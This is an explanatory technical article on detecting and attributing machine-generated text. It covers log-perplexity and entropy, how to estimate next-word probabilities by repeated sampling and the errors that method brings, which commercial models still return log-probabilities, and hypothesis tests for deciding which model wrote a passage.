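# Detecting machine-generated text by re-sampling a model's next-word probabilities, compared with perturbation and regeneration

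## What the detector can see and what it must estimate

Detecting machine-generated text means deciding whether a language model or a person wrote a passage. Universities, publishers and journals want to know partly because writers often don't disclose that they used AI. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, cite figures for 7,177 submitted manuscripts, where 36% of the abstracts contained some AI-generated text but only 9% of the papers disclosed any AI use.

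Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled human and machine texts. Others look for a watermark, a statistical signal that the model's provider plants in the text as the model produces it. Zero-shot detectors need neither labelled training texts nor the provider's help. Many of them score a passage using the probabilities a language model assigns to its words.

The source model is the model that wrote the text, if a model wrote it. The scoring model is the model whose probabilities the detector uses. The two may be the same. When the source model's probabilities are unavailable, the detector can use an open model as a stand-in model (called a "surrogate" or "proxy" in many papers).

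Three approaches to zero-shot detection use a model in different ways. Re-sampling draws the next word many times after the same preceding text and counts how often each word appears. Perturbation compares the probability of a text with that of slightly altered copies. Regeneration uses a model to rewrite or continue part of the text, then compares the result with the original.

### How a model produces a sentence

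A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. Radvand and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. After "The sun", suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.40, "was" 0.25, "also" 0.20, "shines" 0.10, "beautiful" 0.03 and everything else 0.02. If the software draws "also", the model computes a new distribution in which "rises" has a probability of 0.88, because of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*. If the software had drawn "is" instead, the probability of "rises" would have been 0.001. A word's probability therefore depends on all the text before it, including the user's prompt, which the detector usually doesn't have.

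Inside the model, each candidate token $y$ at position $n$ first receives a raw score called a logit, $z_n(y)$, which can be any real number. The software converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum (settings such as temperature reshape the distribution before the draw). The log-probability of a token is therefore

$$\log p_n(y) = z_n(y) - \log \sum_{k} e^{z_n(k)}$$

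where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and the rarer the token, the further below zero they lie. Averaging them over a text of $N$ tokens and flipping the sign gives the log-perplexity:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n(y_n)$$

This is the usual measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. With natural logarithms, "also rises" after "The sun" scores (1.61 + 0.13)/2, or about 0.87. Radvand and colleagues contrast it with "The sun dances quietly", whose last two words have probabilities of 0.005 and 0.007 and score about 5.13.

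Is 0.87 low? That depends on how predictable the text was at those points. Entropy supplies the yardstick, since it is the surprise the model expects at a position, averaged over its own distribution. Over a whole text the average entropy is

$$h = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{y} p_n(y)\log p_n(y)$$

If "everything else" counts as a single token, the entropy is about 1.45 after "The sun" and 0.53 after "The sun also", for an average of 0.99. The score for "dances quietly" is far from this average, while "also rises" scored 0.87, which is close to it, as one would expect of words drawn from the model itself.

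Log-perplexity requires only the probability of the word that occurs at each position, while entropy requires the model's entire distribution there, including the probabilities of thousands of words that do not appear in the text.

### Why machine text is less surprising

The classic account comes from Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), who introduced *GLTR*, a tool that colours each word of a text by its rank among a model's predictions. They argued that most systems draw from the top of the next-word distribution to sound fluent, whereas people use unlikely words even where the context makes the next word fairly obvious. The tool's three tests used each word's probability, its rank among the candidates, and the entropy of the distribution at that point.

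*GLTR: Statistical Detection and Visualization of Generated Text* compared three sources of machine text with three of human text, using 50 articles from each. The machine texts came from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at two settings, and from the *Washington Post*'s automatic reporting system. The human texts came from children's books, *New York Times* articles and scientific abstracts. When GPT-2 ranked the words, the human texts used words outside its top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as the machine texts did. A simple classifier based on these ranks reached an AUROC of 0.87 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect separation). Ranking the words with BERT, which had written none of the texts, gave 0.85, an early sign that a detector can use a different model from the one that wrote the text. Average probability alone gave 0.71, and the result varied widely with the sources used for testing.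 In a separate trial with 35 students, a display that coloured words by rank raised the share of texts they judged correctly from 54% to 72%.

These results are about GPT-2, and the tendency they show depends on the generator. Gehrmann and colleagues noted that researchers in 2008 had found the opposite pattern in entropy, and they attributed the change to better language models. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content*, judged that simple features of this kind fail as models become more varied and write better. They also report the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that detectors often flag Shakespeare and the Bible as machine-written, because those texts appear so often in training data that models assign them high probabilities. A low log-perplexity means that a text is predictable to the scoring model, which can be because a machine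 wrote it or because it was common in the training data.

### Four levels of access

A detector that has the model's full next-word distributions can compute everything above exactly. Anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model, such as one from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen or Gemma families, has these distributions.

Some commercial interfaces return only the top few log-probabilities at each position, perhaps five or twenty. The detector must then estimate the rest of the distribution before it can compute an entropy. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed one way to do this. The simplest version of its method gives each unreported rank a fixed fraction of the probability of the rank above it, choosing the fraction so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

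*Glimpse* also needs the probability of each token in the text being tested. Older completion interfaces reported this for text that the user submitted, but newer ones tend to report log-probabilities only for text the model generates. Google's *Content generation parameters*, for example, describes them as covering the top candidates "at each generation step". A detector can instead submit the text up to some point and request one more token, but if the actual next token is not among the listed candidates, the result shows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed.

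With sampling access, the detector receives only text, not the model's probabilities. It can still request the next word repeatedly and use the frequency of each result to estimate the probability of the word that occurs in the passage and the rest of the distribution.

Finally, the detector may have no access to the source model, because the provider has retired it, a company runs it privately, or nobody knows which model to suspect. The detector must then use a substitute model, whose next-word probabilities will differ from the source model's by an unknown amount.

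### What commercial models return in December 2026

Radvand and colleagues report that log-probabilities are available from OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, Cohere's Chat interface and, "when supported by the selected model", Google's generateContent interface for Gemini. They place Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini Live among those that return none. Their list of sources overstates the availability of log-probabilities from the newest OpenAI and Google models.

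Whether OpenAI provides log-probabilities now depends on the model. The company's interface reference still offers them as an optional output, but *Using GPT-6.2* lists them, along with temperature, as unsupported parameters for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A detector can still sample words from these models, but the guide directs users of the "none" and "minimal" reasoning settings to "low", so a sampled word may follow hidden reasoning. If it does, its frequency across samples may not match the model's next-token probability directly after the same text.

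Older OpenAI models return more information about token probabilities. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user confirmed that a request to GPT-4.1 nano for the 20 most likely tokens worked. In tests that developers posted in spring 2026 under *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 all returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but asking for two or more alternatives often produced a server error on GPT-5.2 and 5.4. This access will shrink when OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027 and GPT-5.1 on April 1.

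Google has withdrawn some of the access to log-probabilities that it once offered. In 2025 Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. In 2026 users reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests that had worked the day before now failed with a message that the model did not support the feature. Another user, J_Kvt, asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that the system was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a user in the earlier thread had lost them on that model too.

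There is only indirect evidence about whether Gemini 4 provides log-probabilities. Google's migration guide, as of December 3, does not mention them. It tells developers to remove temperature settings, requests for more than one candidate answer, and prefilled model turns, which supply the start of a reply for the model to continue. All three would have been useful for re-sampling. The sensible assumption is that Gemini 4 offers sampling access only, which a single test request would confirm or refute.

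Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers using Claude through OpenAI's software tools, marks both log-probability parameters as "ignored" and limits each request to one answer. Ignored fields mostly produce no error message, so a program written for another provider may run normally but receive no probabilities.

### Two ambiguous words

"Black-box" means different things in different papers. Yang and colleagues apply it when the detector cannot see the source model's logits. Bao and colleagues apply it when the detector reaches the scoring model only through a provider's interface, and they point out that their usage departs from the survey's. Radvand and colleagues reserve it for sampling access to the model under suspicion. The same set-up can therefore carry opposite labels:

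| What the detector uses | Yang and colleagues | Bao and colleagues | Radvand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source model's weights | white-box | white-box | white-box |
| A few log-probabilities from the source model's interface | white-box | black-box | white-box |
| Sampled text from the source model | black-box | black-box | black-box |
| An open stand-in model; source model hidden | black-box | white-box | no access |

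The bottom row causes the most trouble in practice. DetectGPT, the best-known perturbation detector, can run in "black-box" mode on text from a closed model, but it still needs log-probabilities for the original text and every altered copy, which it takes from a stand-in model. Despite the label, someone who has only sampling access and no machine that can run an open model cannot use it. When reading a paper, it helps to check which model supplies the numbers and what that model must return.

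The term "zero-shot" can also mislead, though less seriously. It means that nobody has trained a classifier on labelled human and machine texts, but as Bao and colleagues explain, someone must still choose the score above which a text counts as machine-written. That threshold determines how many human writers the detector wrongly flags, and choosing it well usually requires a sample of human writing similar to the texts being checked. The distinction between zero-shot and trained detectors can also be unclear. GLTR's three tests need no training, but the AUROC figures above come from a classifier that Gehrmann and colleagues trained on the results of those tests, and Yang and colleagues classify GLTR as a trained detector.

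### Measures of accuracy

The most common figure in this literature, AUROC, sidesteps the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged as the threshold moves.)

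A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly. Yang and colleagues warn that two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.99 may differ greatly in use. As a hypothetical example, suppose detector A ranks 99% of machine texts above every human text and the remaining 1% below them all, while detector B ranks 2% of human texts above half of the machine texts and makes no other mistakes. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. If each may flag at most 1% of human texts, detector A catches 99% of the machine texts but detector B catches only 50%, because any threshold low enough to catch more would also flag the 2% of human texts with high scores.

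That second figure, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, is the more informative of the two for accusations against individuals. A 1% false-positive rate still means that a university checking 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves will wrongly flag about 100 of them.

Macro F1 judges the final labels instead of the scores, and it also works for attribution, where the detector has to say which of several models wrote a text. For each class, precision is the share of texts given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of texts deserving the label that receive it. F1 is their harmonic mean:

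$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A detector that labels every text human has 90% accuracy on a set of 90 human texts and 10 machine texts. Its F1 is 0.95 for the human class and 0 for the machine class, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

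## Estimating a word's probability by repeated sampling

When a provider returns only text, a detector can still estimate a word's probability by counting. If a model gives "also" a probability of 0.20 after "The sun", about 20 in every 100 fresh continuations of "The sun" should begin with "also". The procedure for one word is:

1. Cut the passage just before the target word and keep what comes before the cut.
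2. Ask the model to continue that text.
3. Keep the first word of the answer and discard the rest.
4. Repeat the same request until there are $m$ answers.
5. Divide the number of answers that match the target word by $m$.

Suppose 23 of 100 answers to "The sun" begin with "also". The estimate is then 0.23. To score the next word, "rises", the detector sends "The sun also", using the passage's own words whatever the model answered before, so every position needs its own set of draws. If $o_1,\dots,o_m$ are the first words of the answers and $y_n$ is the target word, the estimate is

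$$\hat p_n(y_n) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{o_j = y_n\}$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The idea comes from *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), which addresses a different problem, how to discover the way a company's software picks tokens from a model's distribution. Many systems remove the unlikely tokens first. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Ippolito and colleagues sent the same prompt repeatedly, kept the first token of each answer and counted the different tokens. To estimate $p$, they also needed a reference distribution, which they built for GPT-3 from 1,000 draws.

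Shi, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Words Only Still Help*, applied the same counting to the words of a suspect text. They prompted the model with "Please continue writing the following text, starting from the next word:", followed by the text up to the cut.

### The size of the error

Each draw matches the target word with probability $p$. Scored as 1 or 0, a single draw has a variance of $p(1-p)$. If the draws are independent, the count of matches has a variance of $mp(1-p)$, and dividing the count by $m$ divides the variance by $m^2$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true probability, is therefore

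$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}, \qquad \frac{\text{SE}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pm}}$$

The chance that the word never comes up at all is $(1-p)^m$. With 100 draws, three words of different rarity give these results:

| True probability | Standard error | Relative error | Chance of no match | Draws needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.049 | 12% | practically zero | 150 |
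| 0.05 | 0.022 | 44% | 0.6% | 1,900 |
| 0.002 | 0.0045 | 223% | 82% | 49,900 |

The rarest word has the smallest standard error, but this does not make its estimated log-probability the most accurate, because the error in a log-probability depends on the relative error in the probability. A 12% error in a probability changes its natural logarithm by about 0.12 nats (the unit of surprise for natural logarithms). Halving the relative error takes four times as many draws.

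Much of this noise cancels over a whole text because the errors at different positions are independent. Averaging over 200 words makes the random part about 14 times smaller. Errors that all point in the same direction do not cancel, however long the text is. Rare words and entropy estimates both produce such errors.

### Words that never come up

If a word in the passage never appears among the draws, its estimated probability is zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single such word makes the passage's estimated log-perplexity infinite, however accurate the other estimates are. This will happen often, particularly with human writing, which Gehrmann and colleagues found to contain more words that a model ranks low.

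The table shows several ways to give the missing word a finite score at 100 draws. For comparison, a word with a true probability of 0.002 should score 6.21 nats.

| Remedy | Value for a word never drawn | Surprise in nats | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of $1/(2m)$ | 0.005 | 5.30 | The choice of floor is arbitrary |
| Add half a match and half a miss | 0.00495 | 5.31 | Estimates for different words no longer add up to 1 |
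| Add one to the count of every word in a vocabulary of 100,000 | 0.00001 | 11.51 | A word drawn 40 times falls from 0.40 to 0.0004 |
| Clip at 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.91 | Very rare words all score alike |
| Drop the word | none | none | Evidence disappears |

A floor is the simplest remedy, but its level affects the result. Lowering it from 0.005 to 0.0001 adds 3.9 nats for each word missing from the samples. If a 200-word passage has ten such words, its log-perplexity rises by about 0.2, so a threshold chosen with one floor should not be used with another.

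Smoothing adds a small amount to the counts. The textbook version adds one for every word in the vocabulary, which fails badly here because the 100,000 added counts far outweigh the 100 real observations. Treating each position as a choice between the target word and all other words avoids this problem, and gives a word drawn $c$ times in $m$ samples an estimated probability of $(c+\tfrac{1}{2})/(m+1)$. This estimate works for log-perplexity but not for entropy, which needs a complete distribution.

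Radvand and colleagues analyse clipping, which raises every probability below a chosen level $\tau$ to $\tau$ before taking the logarithm. With $\tau = 0.001$, no word can score more than 6.91 nats. Clipping alone would make the scoring model's own text look slightly too predictable, so they add a correction at each position:

$$r_{\tau,n} = \sum_{y:\;0 < p_n(y) < \tau} p_n(y)\,\log\frac{\tau}{p_n(y)}$$

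This correction makes the expected score of text from the scoring model equal the model's entropy again. However, it is defined for exact probabilities, and sampling cannot estimate it at this level. With 1,000 draws or fewer, any word that appears has an estimated probability of at least 0.001, so the estimated correction is always zero and clipping has the same effect as a floor.

Shi and colleagues first run a small stand-in model over the text and exclude any word whose estimation error would exceed 1.2 times its probability. If "error" means one standard error, the cutoff at 100 draws is a probability of about 0.007, and a word at the cutoff still has an even chance of never appearing in the draws. The estimates therefore still need a floor or some smoothing.

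Shi and colleagues choose which words to exclude before sampling, so the choice does not depend on which words are sampled. Excluding words afterwards because their count was zero would remove the most surprising words from every text. Human texts would usually lose more of these words, and so would look more predictable than they are.

None of these remedies recovers the missing information. With 100 draws, the smallest nonzero estimate is 0.01, a surprisal of 4.61 nats. Words with true probabilities of 0.002 and 0.00001 will usually both have a count of zero, so the detector cannot tell them apart.

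### Entropy comes out too low

The detector can also estimate entropy from the same draws. It tallies every first word that appeared, turns the tallies into proportions and applies the entropy formula. The estimate is too low on average, and no remedy for zero counts of the target word corrects this.

Part of the reason is that the entropy estimate from $m$ draws can never exceed $\log m$. A distribution over $K$ words has an entropy of at most $\log K$, which it reaches when all the words are equally likely, and $m$ draws can show at most $m$ different words. The limit is 2.3 nats for 10 draws, 4.6 for 100 and 6.9 for 1,000. If a model chooses evenly among 50 words, the true entropy is 3.9 nats, but the estimate from ten draws is at most 2.3.

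The entropy estimate is also too low on average when the true entropy is well below the ceiling, because a small sample misses some words and exaggerates the share of others. After "The sun", the six-word distribution used earlier (0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02) has an entropy of 1.45 nats, but estimates from ten draws average 1.20. With many draws, the shortfall is roughly $(K-1)/(2m)$ for $K$ possible words and $m$ draws, so estimates from 100 draws would average about 1.42. Real distributions include many more than six words, which makes the shortfall larger. It is largest where many words are plausible, such as at the start of a sentence, and smallest where one word is almost certain.

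### Choosing the settings

Radvand and colleagues count tokens, while Shi and colleagues count words. Words are easier to count when the interface returns plain text, because the model's token boundaries may be unknown. But if the output is limited to one token, "sun" and the first piece of "sunlight" may look identical. Shi and colleagues allowed two tokens on OpenAI's interface, but a word made of three tokens can never match in full under that limit. Capital letters, quotation marks and attached punctuation also need a fixed rule, since a detector that treats "rises" and "rises." as different words will undercount matches. Ippolito and colleagues avoided much of this trouble by choosing prompts whose natural answers, such as months, are likely to be single tokens in most models, but a detector can't choose the words in the text it tests.

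Shi and colleagues send the model only the 20 words before the target word. This keeps requests short, but the share of draws that match the target then approaches the word's probability after those 20 words, which may differ from its probability after the whole passage. Drawing more samples does not remove this difference. For example, a name introduced three paragraphs earlier is predictable from the full passage but not from the last 20 words. Even the full passage usually doesn't include the original prompt.

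**Temperature.** Temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_k p(k)^{1/T}}$$

Shi and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the probability of "beautiful" after "The sun" from 0.03 to 0.003 and raises the chance that 100 draws miss it from 5% to 72%. Raising the temperature to 2 changes the probabilities of the two most likely words, "is" and "was", from 0.40 and 0.25 to 0.29 and 0.23. One hundred draws would then put them in the wrong order about 20% of the time, up from about 3%.

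Some words have a count of zero because the software has removed them, so drawing more samples will not produce them. Ippolito and colleagues asked ChatGPT 115 times to report the roll of a twenty-sided die, and only 14 of the 20 numbers appeared. If all the numbers had been equally likely, any given number would have had only a 0.3% chance of never appearing, so chance is a poor explanation for six missing numbers. They inferred that ChatGPT used top-p sampling and estimated $p$ at 0.81, averaged over four prompts. They could not verify this, and noted that a model that assigns uneven probabilities to the numbers could produce a similar pattern. Removing words through top-p sampling also raises the probabilities of the remaining words, by up to 23% when $p$ is 0.81.

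It takes many draws to tell rare words from removed ones. Ippolito and colleagues show that if the software allows $k$ equally likely words, more than $2k\log k$ draws will reveal all of them with probability at least $1-1/k$. For 40 words, that is about 295 draws. Real distributions are uneven, so they need more.

**Independent draws.** Requesting several completions at once is convenient because the model processes the preceding text only once. Where the interface returns one answer per request, as Anthropic's does through OpenAI's software tools, 100 draws take 100 requests. The error formulas hold only if the provider generates each answer afresh. Ippolito and colleagues warn that a service may store an answer and return it again, or reuse the random seed, in which case 100 identical answers may amount to one draw. A service may also spread requests over servers running different models.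 A simple check is to send a prompt with many natural answers several times and see whether the answers vary. Collecting all the draws for a text within a short period and recording the model version also helps. Ippolito and colleagues' ChatGPT results spanned two releases, in December 2022 and January 2023.

### Making a chat model continue a text

A model that only completes text will continue from "The sun". A chat model receives the same words inside a conversation, often with hidden instructions from the provider, and it may comment on the fragment, repeat its last few words or begin a new sentence. Ippolito and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to return tens or hundreds of words, so they had to rephrase their prompts as requests to "write one word for the rest of this sentence".

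Prefilling the start of the model's reply is the cleanest solution, but several current models no longer allow it. Anthropic explains in *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* that prefilling a reply from either model returns an error, as it did with Claude Fable 5. Turning off thinking, the reasoning a model does before it answers, also returns an error. Google tells developers to remove prefilled turns for Gemini 4. For these models, the remaining option is a written instruction such as Shi and colleagues'.

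Users have mostly lost control over temperature as well. Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature or top-p value other than the default, according to LiteLLM, a tool that relays requests to many providers' models. For the older Fable 5, Amazon Web Services' *Claude Fable 5* says temperature must be 1.0 or unset, and top-p must be at least 0.99 or unset. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as settings that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores, so changing the temperature in a request has no effect and produces no warning.

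OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. This implies that a detector can sample from the first three without hidden reasoning and at a temperature its operator chooses. It may also be able to obtain log-probabilities, which would make much of the sampling unnecessary. It is worth checking this with a test request before building on it.

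Losing control of temperature does little harm to re-sampling, because the value that providers now impose on Fable 5 is the one Shi and colleagues chose anyway. Compulsory reasoning is a more serious problem. If the model first writes hidden reasoning $r$ in response to a request $x$, the frequency of a word $y$ approaches

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, r)$$

Repeated sampling estimates the probability that the whole system answers with a given word when asked to continue a fragment. The source model wrote the passage in response to a different request, and any reasoning it did concerned that request. The word's probability in that original setting may be close to the estimate for ordinary words in a predictable sentence, but this isn't guaranteed, and drawing more samples will not reduce the difference. The output limit is also a problem on many reasoning models because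 hidden tokens count towards it, so a limit of two tokens may leave no room for an answer.

One way to judge how much the instruction distorts the estimates is to try it on an open chat model, where the exact next-token probabilities after the bare text are available, and compare these with the frequencies the instruction produces. Agreement on an open model does not prove agreement on a closed one, but a large discrepancy would be a good reason to abandon the method.

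### What happened when researchers sampled every word

Shi and colleagues ran a pilot to test whether such rough estimates are useful. Their full collection held 1,326 human texts from Quora, Reddit, English-language test essays and BBC news, plus seven language models' answers to the same prompts. For the pilot they kept only the five open models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA-2 13B, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 13B), which let them compare estimated probabilities with true ones. The task had six classes, human and the five models, so it combined detection with attribution.

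They estimated the probability of every word in each text and passed the estimates to Sniffer and SeqXGPT, two trained classifiers that normally work from true probabilities. They compared these with RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often train to classify texts from their wording alone. Sniffer and SeqXGPT both improved with more draws. At 100 draws per word, macro F1 was 14.3% higher than RoBERTa's, though still lower than with true probabilities.

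The researchers then varied the sampling temperature, and accuracy fell at both ends of the range. They attribute this to target words that were never sampled at low temperatures, and to probabilities so close together at high temperatures that slight sampling noise changed their order. Both effects follow from the error formulas.

The pilot is good evidence that counts from 100 draws preserve much of the difference between models' word choices, but weaker evidence about today's commercial models. Shi and colleagues ran the five models on their own machines, where no provider could store answers, alter prompts or insert hidden reasoning, and the newest model dates from 2023. The classifiers had also seen labelled examples from every model in the test, so they could learn to allow for systematic errors in the estimates, which a fixed formula cannot do.

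The number of draws is the other obstacle. Texts in the full collection average 178 words, so sampling every position 100 times takes about 17,800 draws per text for each candidate model. Shi and colleagues judged this many draws impractical and then developed POGER, which samples only ten words per text.

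## A test that needs no training, built on sampled probabilities

Sniffer and SeqXGPT had to be trained on labelled examples to recognise the estimated probabilities typical of each author. A fixed formula can replace that training. It compares a passage's surprisal, or how improbable its words are under the scoring model, with the surprisal expected from the model's next-word probabilities. Both can be estimated from the same sampled words.

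Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025) presented the first version of this test, which required exact probabilities, in *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities*. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* later extended the test to models that return only text. One aim of the first version was to supply proofs. In it, they criticise DetectGPT and other zero-shot detectors for relying on heuristics that work well in practice but guarantee no error rate, which makes them unfit for uses such as regulatory compliance.

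### Comparing surprise with entropy

Call the scoring model A. At each position in a passage of $N$ tokens, the detector draws $m$ samples from A and turns the counts into an estimated distribution $\hat p_n$. It then computes the passage's log-perplexity and A's average entropy as before, with the estimates in place of exact probabilities:

$$\hat\ell_A = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \hat p_n(y_n), \qquad \hat h_A = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{y}\hat p_n(y)\log \hat p_n(y)$$

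If A wrote the passage, its log-perplexity should be close to A's entropy, as it was for "also rises". If someone else wrote it, the log-perplexity settles near the cross-entropy, which is the average surprise of the other author's words under A's probabilities. For most human writing, the cross-entropy is higher than A's entropy.

Here is the calculation for four words.

| Word | Estimated probability | Surprise in nats | Entropy | Difference |
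|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.0 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.2 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.3 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 2.9 | +1.01 |
| Average | | 2.03 | 1.85 | +0.18 |

The log-perplexity exceeds the entropy by 0.18 nats, almost entirely because of the fourth word. Its estimated probability of 0.02 means that two of the 100 draws matched it. One match would have raised the gap to 0.35 nats, and three would have lowered it to 0.08.

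There are two ways to turn the gap into a verdict. The two-sided rule attributes the passage to A if the gap is small in either direction:

$$|\hat\ell_A - \hat h_A| \le t$$

The one-sided rule attributes it to A unless the log-perplexity is too far above the entropy:

$$\hat\ell_A - \hat h_A \le t$$

With a threshold $t$ of 0.3, both rules attribute the four words to A. The rules can give different results for very predictable text. If the words had probabilities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.25 and the same entropies, the log-perplexity would be 0.79 and the gap −1.06. The two-sided rule would then reject A as the author, while the one-sided rule would accept it.

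The two-sided rule is suited to testing whether this model wrote this text at these settings, but it can fail if the settings differ. At a temperature of 0.5, the words a model writes after "The sun" have an average surprise of 1.19 nats under its ordinary distribution, compared with an entropy of 1.45. Over a long text with similar words, a two-sided test with a threshold of 0.2 would reject the model's own output as too predictable. The one-sided rule avoids this mistake, but it also classifies famous human texts that the model learned in training, such as passages from the Bible, as machine-written. The one-sided rule is usually the better choice for someone who wants to know whether a machine wrote an essay but does not know the temperature.

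The significance of a raw gap also depends on the text's length. The surprise of a word drawn after "The sun" has a standard deviation of 0.66 nats. If every position varied this much, chance would typically move the average over four words by 0.33 nats, so a gap of 0.18 could easily be due to chance. Over 200 words, chance would typically move the average by only 0.05, and the same gap would be nearly four standard errors from zero. A detector for texts of different lengths therefore needs either a threshold that tightens as the text grows or a score that divides the gap by its expected variation, as Fast-DetectGPT's does.

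### Choosing between candidate models

Attribution uses a simpler rule. The detector computes the passage's log-perplexity under each candidate and chooses the model with the lowest:

$$\hat M = \arg\min_{M}\;\hat\ell_M$$

If A wrote the passage, the expected difference between its log-perplexity under B and under A is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures the extra surprise from using B's probabilities for A's words. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities at every position. So if the models differ, the passage will have lower log-perplexity under A than under B, given exact probabilities and enough text.

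This comparison can detect differences that the entropy test misses. Suppose A always chooses among three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, while B chooses the first two with a probability of 0.5 each and never uses the third. A's entropy is 1.04 nats. B's words also have an average surprise of 1.04 nats under A, so the entropy test cannot distinguish B's text from A's, however long the text is. But B's words have an average surprise of 0.69 nats under B, so the attribution rule picks B.

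The attribution rule also has the advantage of not needing an entropy estimate, which small samples bias downward. But it needs a full set of draws from every candidate model, and it always selects one of them. If a person wrote the essay, it will still select the model under which the essay is least surprising. The rule is safe only when the list of candidates is complete, or when an entropy test has first ruled out a human author.

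Radvand and colleagues consider institutions that allow one model and forbid the rest. Their example is the University of Michigan, which runs its own assistants, U-M GPT and UM Maizey. A course might let students use UM Maizey for an assignment but not ChatGPT, so the question is which model wrote the text. The comparison also works between a group of permitted models and a group of forbidden ones.

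*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) also treats attribution as a hypothesis test, but for computer code. Its test assesses how likely a set of code samples is to have come from one suspect model. This lets someone with many files from the same source pool the evidence, which a teacher with only one essay can't do.

### Why longer texts produce fewer errors

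Words in a text are not independent, since an early choice such as "also" after "The sun" changes the distribution of every later word. The usual argument that averages converge as data accumulate assumes independent observations, so it does not apply here. The test still works because it subtracts the entropy at each position, which is calculated given the preceding words.

Whatever A has written so far, the difference between the next word's surprise and the entropy at that point averages zero over A's possible next words. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a series of fair games where earlier results may decide which game comes next. Positive and negative differences tend to cancel, so the total grows much more slowly than the number of words, and the average difference per word shrinks towards zero.

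A word's surprise has no upper limit, so one enormous loss could still distort the average, but very surprising words are rare in A's own text. A word with a surprise above $s$ nats has a probability below $e^{-s}$, and the vocabulary has only $K$ words, so the chance of drawing any such word is less than $Ke^{-s}$. For a vocabulary of 50,000, A has at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a word with a surprise above 20 nats, and at most about a 7 in 10 million chance of drawing one above 25.

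Radvand and colleagues combine these two facts into a bound. If A wrote the text, then for any gap $t$

$$P\big(|\ell_A - h_A| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\left[-\frac{Nt}{c\log K}\,\min\left(1, \frac{t}{c\log K}\right)\right]$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that is the same for every scoring model. The length $N$ appears in the exponent, which is what "exponentially small" means here. If the exponential factor is 0.1 for 200 tokens, it is 0.01 for 400 and 0.001 for 600. For small gaps the exponent depends on $t^2$, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as much text.

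This bound limits the chance of rejecting a text that A did write. Limiting the chance of attributing another author's text to A, which includes falsely accusing a person, takes a second bound and stronger assumptions. The second bound treats the other author as a random process with its own next-word probabilities, which is natural for a language model but an idealisation for a person. It also assumes a minimum separation between that author and A, which in the first version of the test for two known models is a minimum average KL divergence over the text. Nobody can measure a student's next-word probabilities, so nobody can check that a particular student satisfies this assumption. Someone who writes very predictable prose may not, and the second bound would then not apply to that person.

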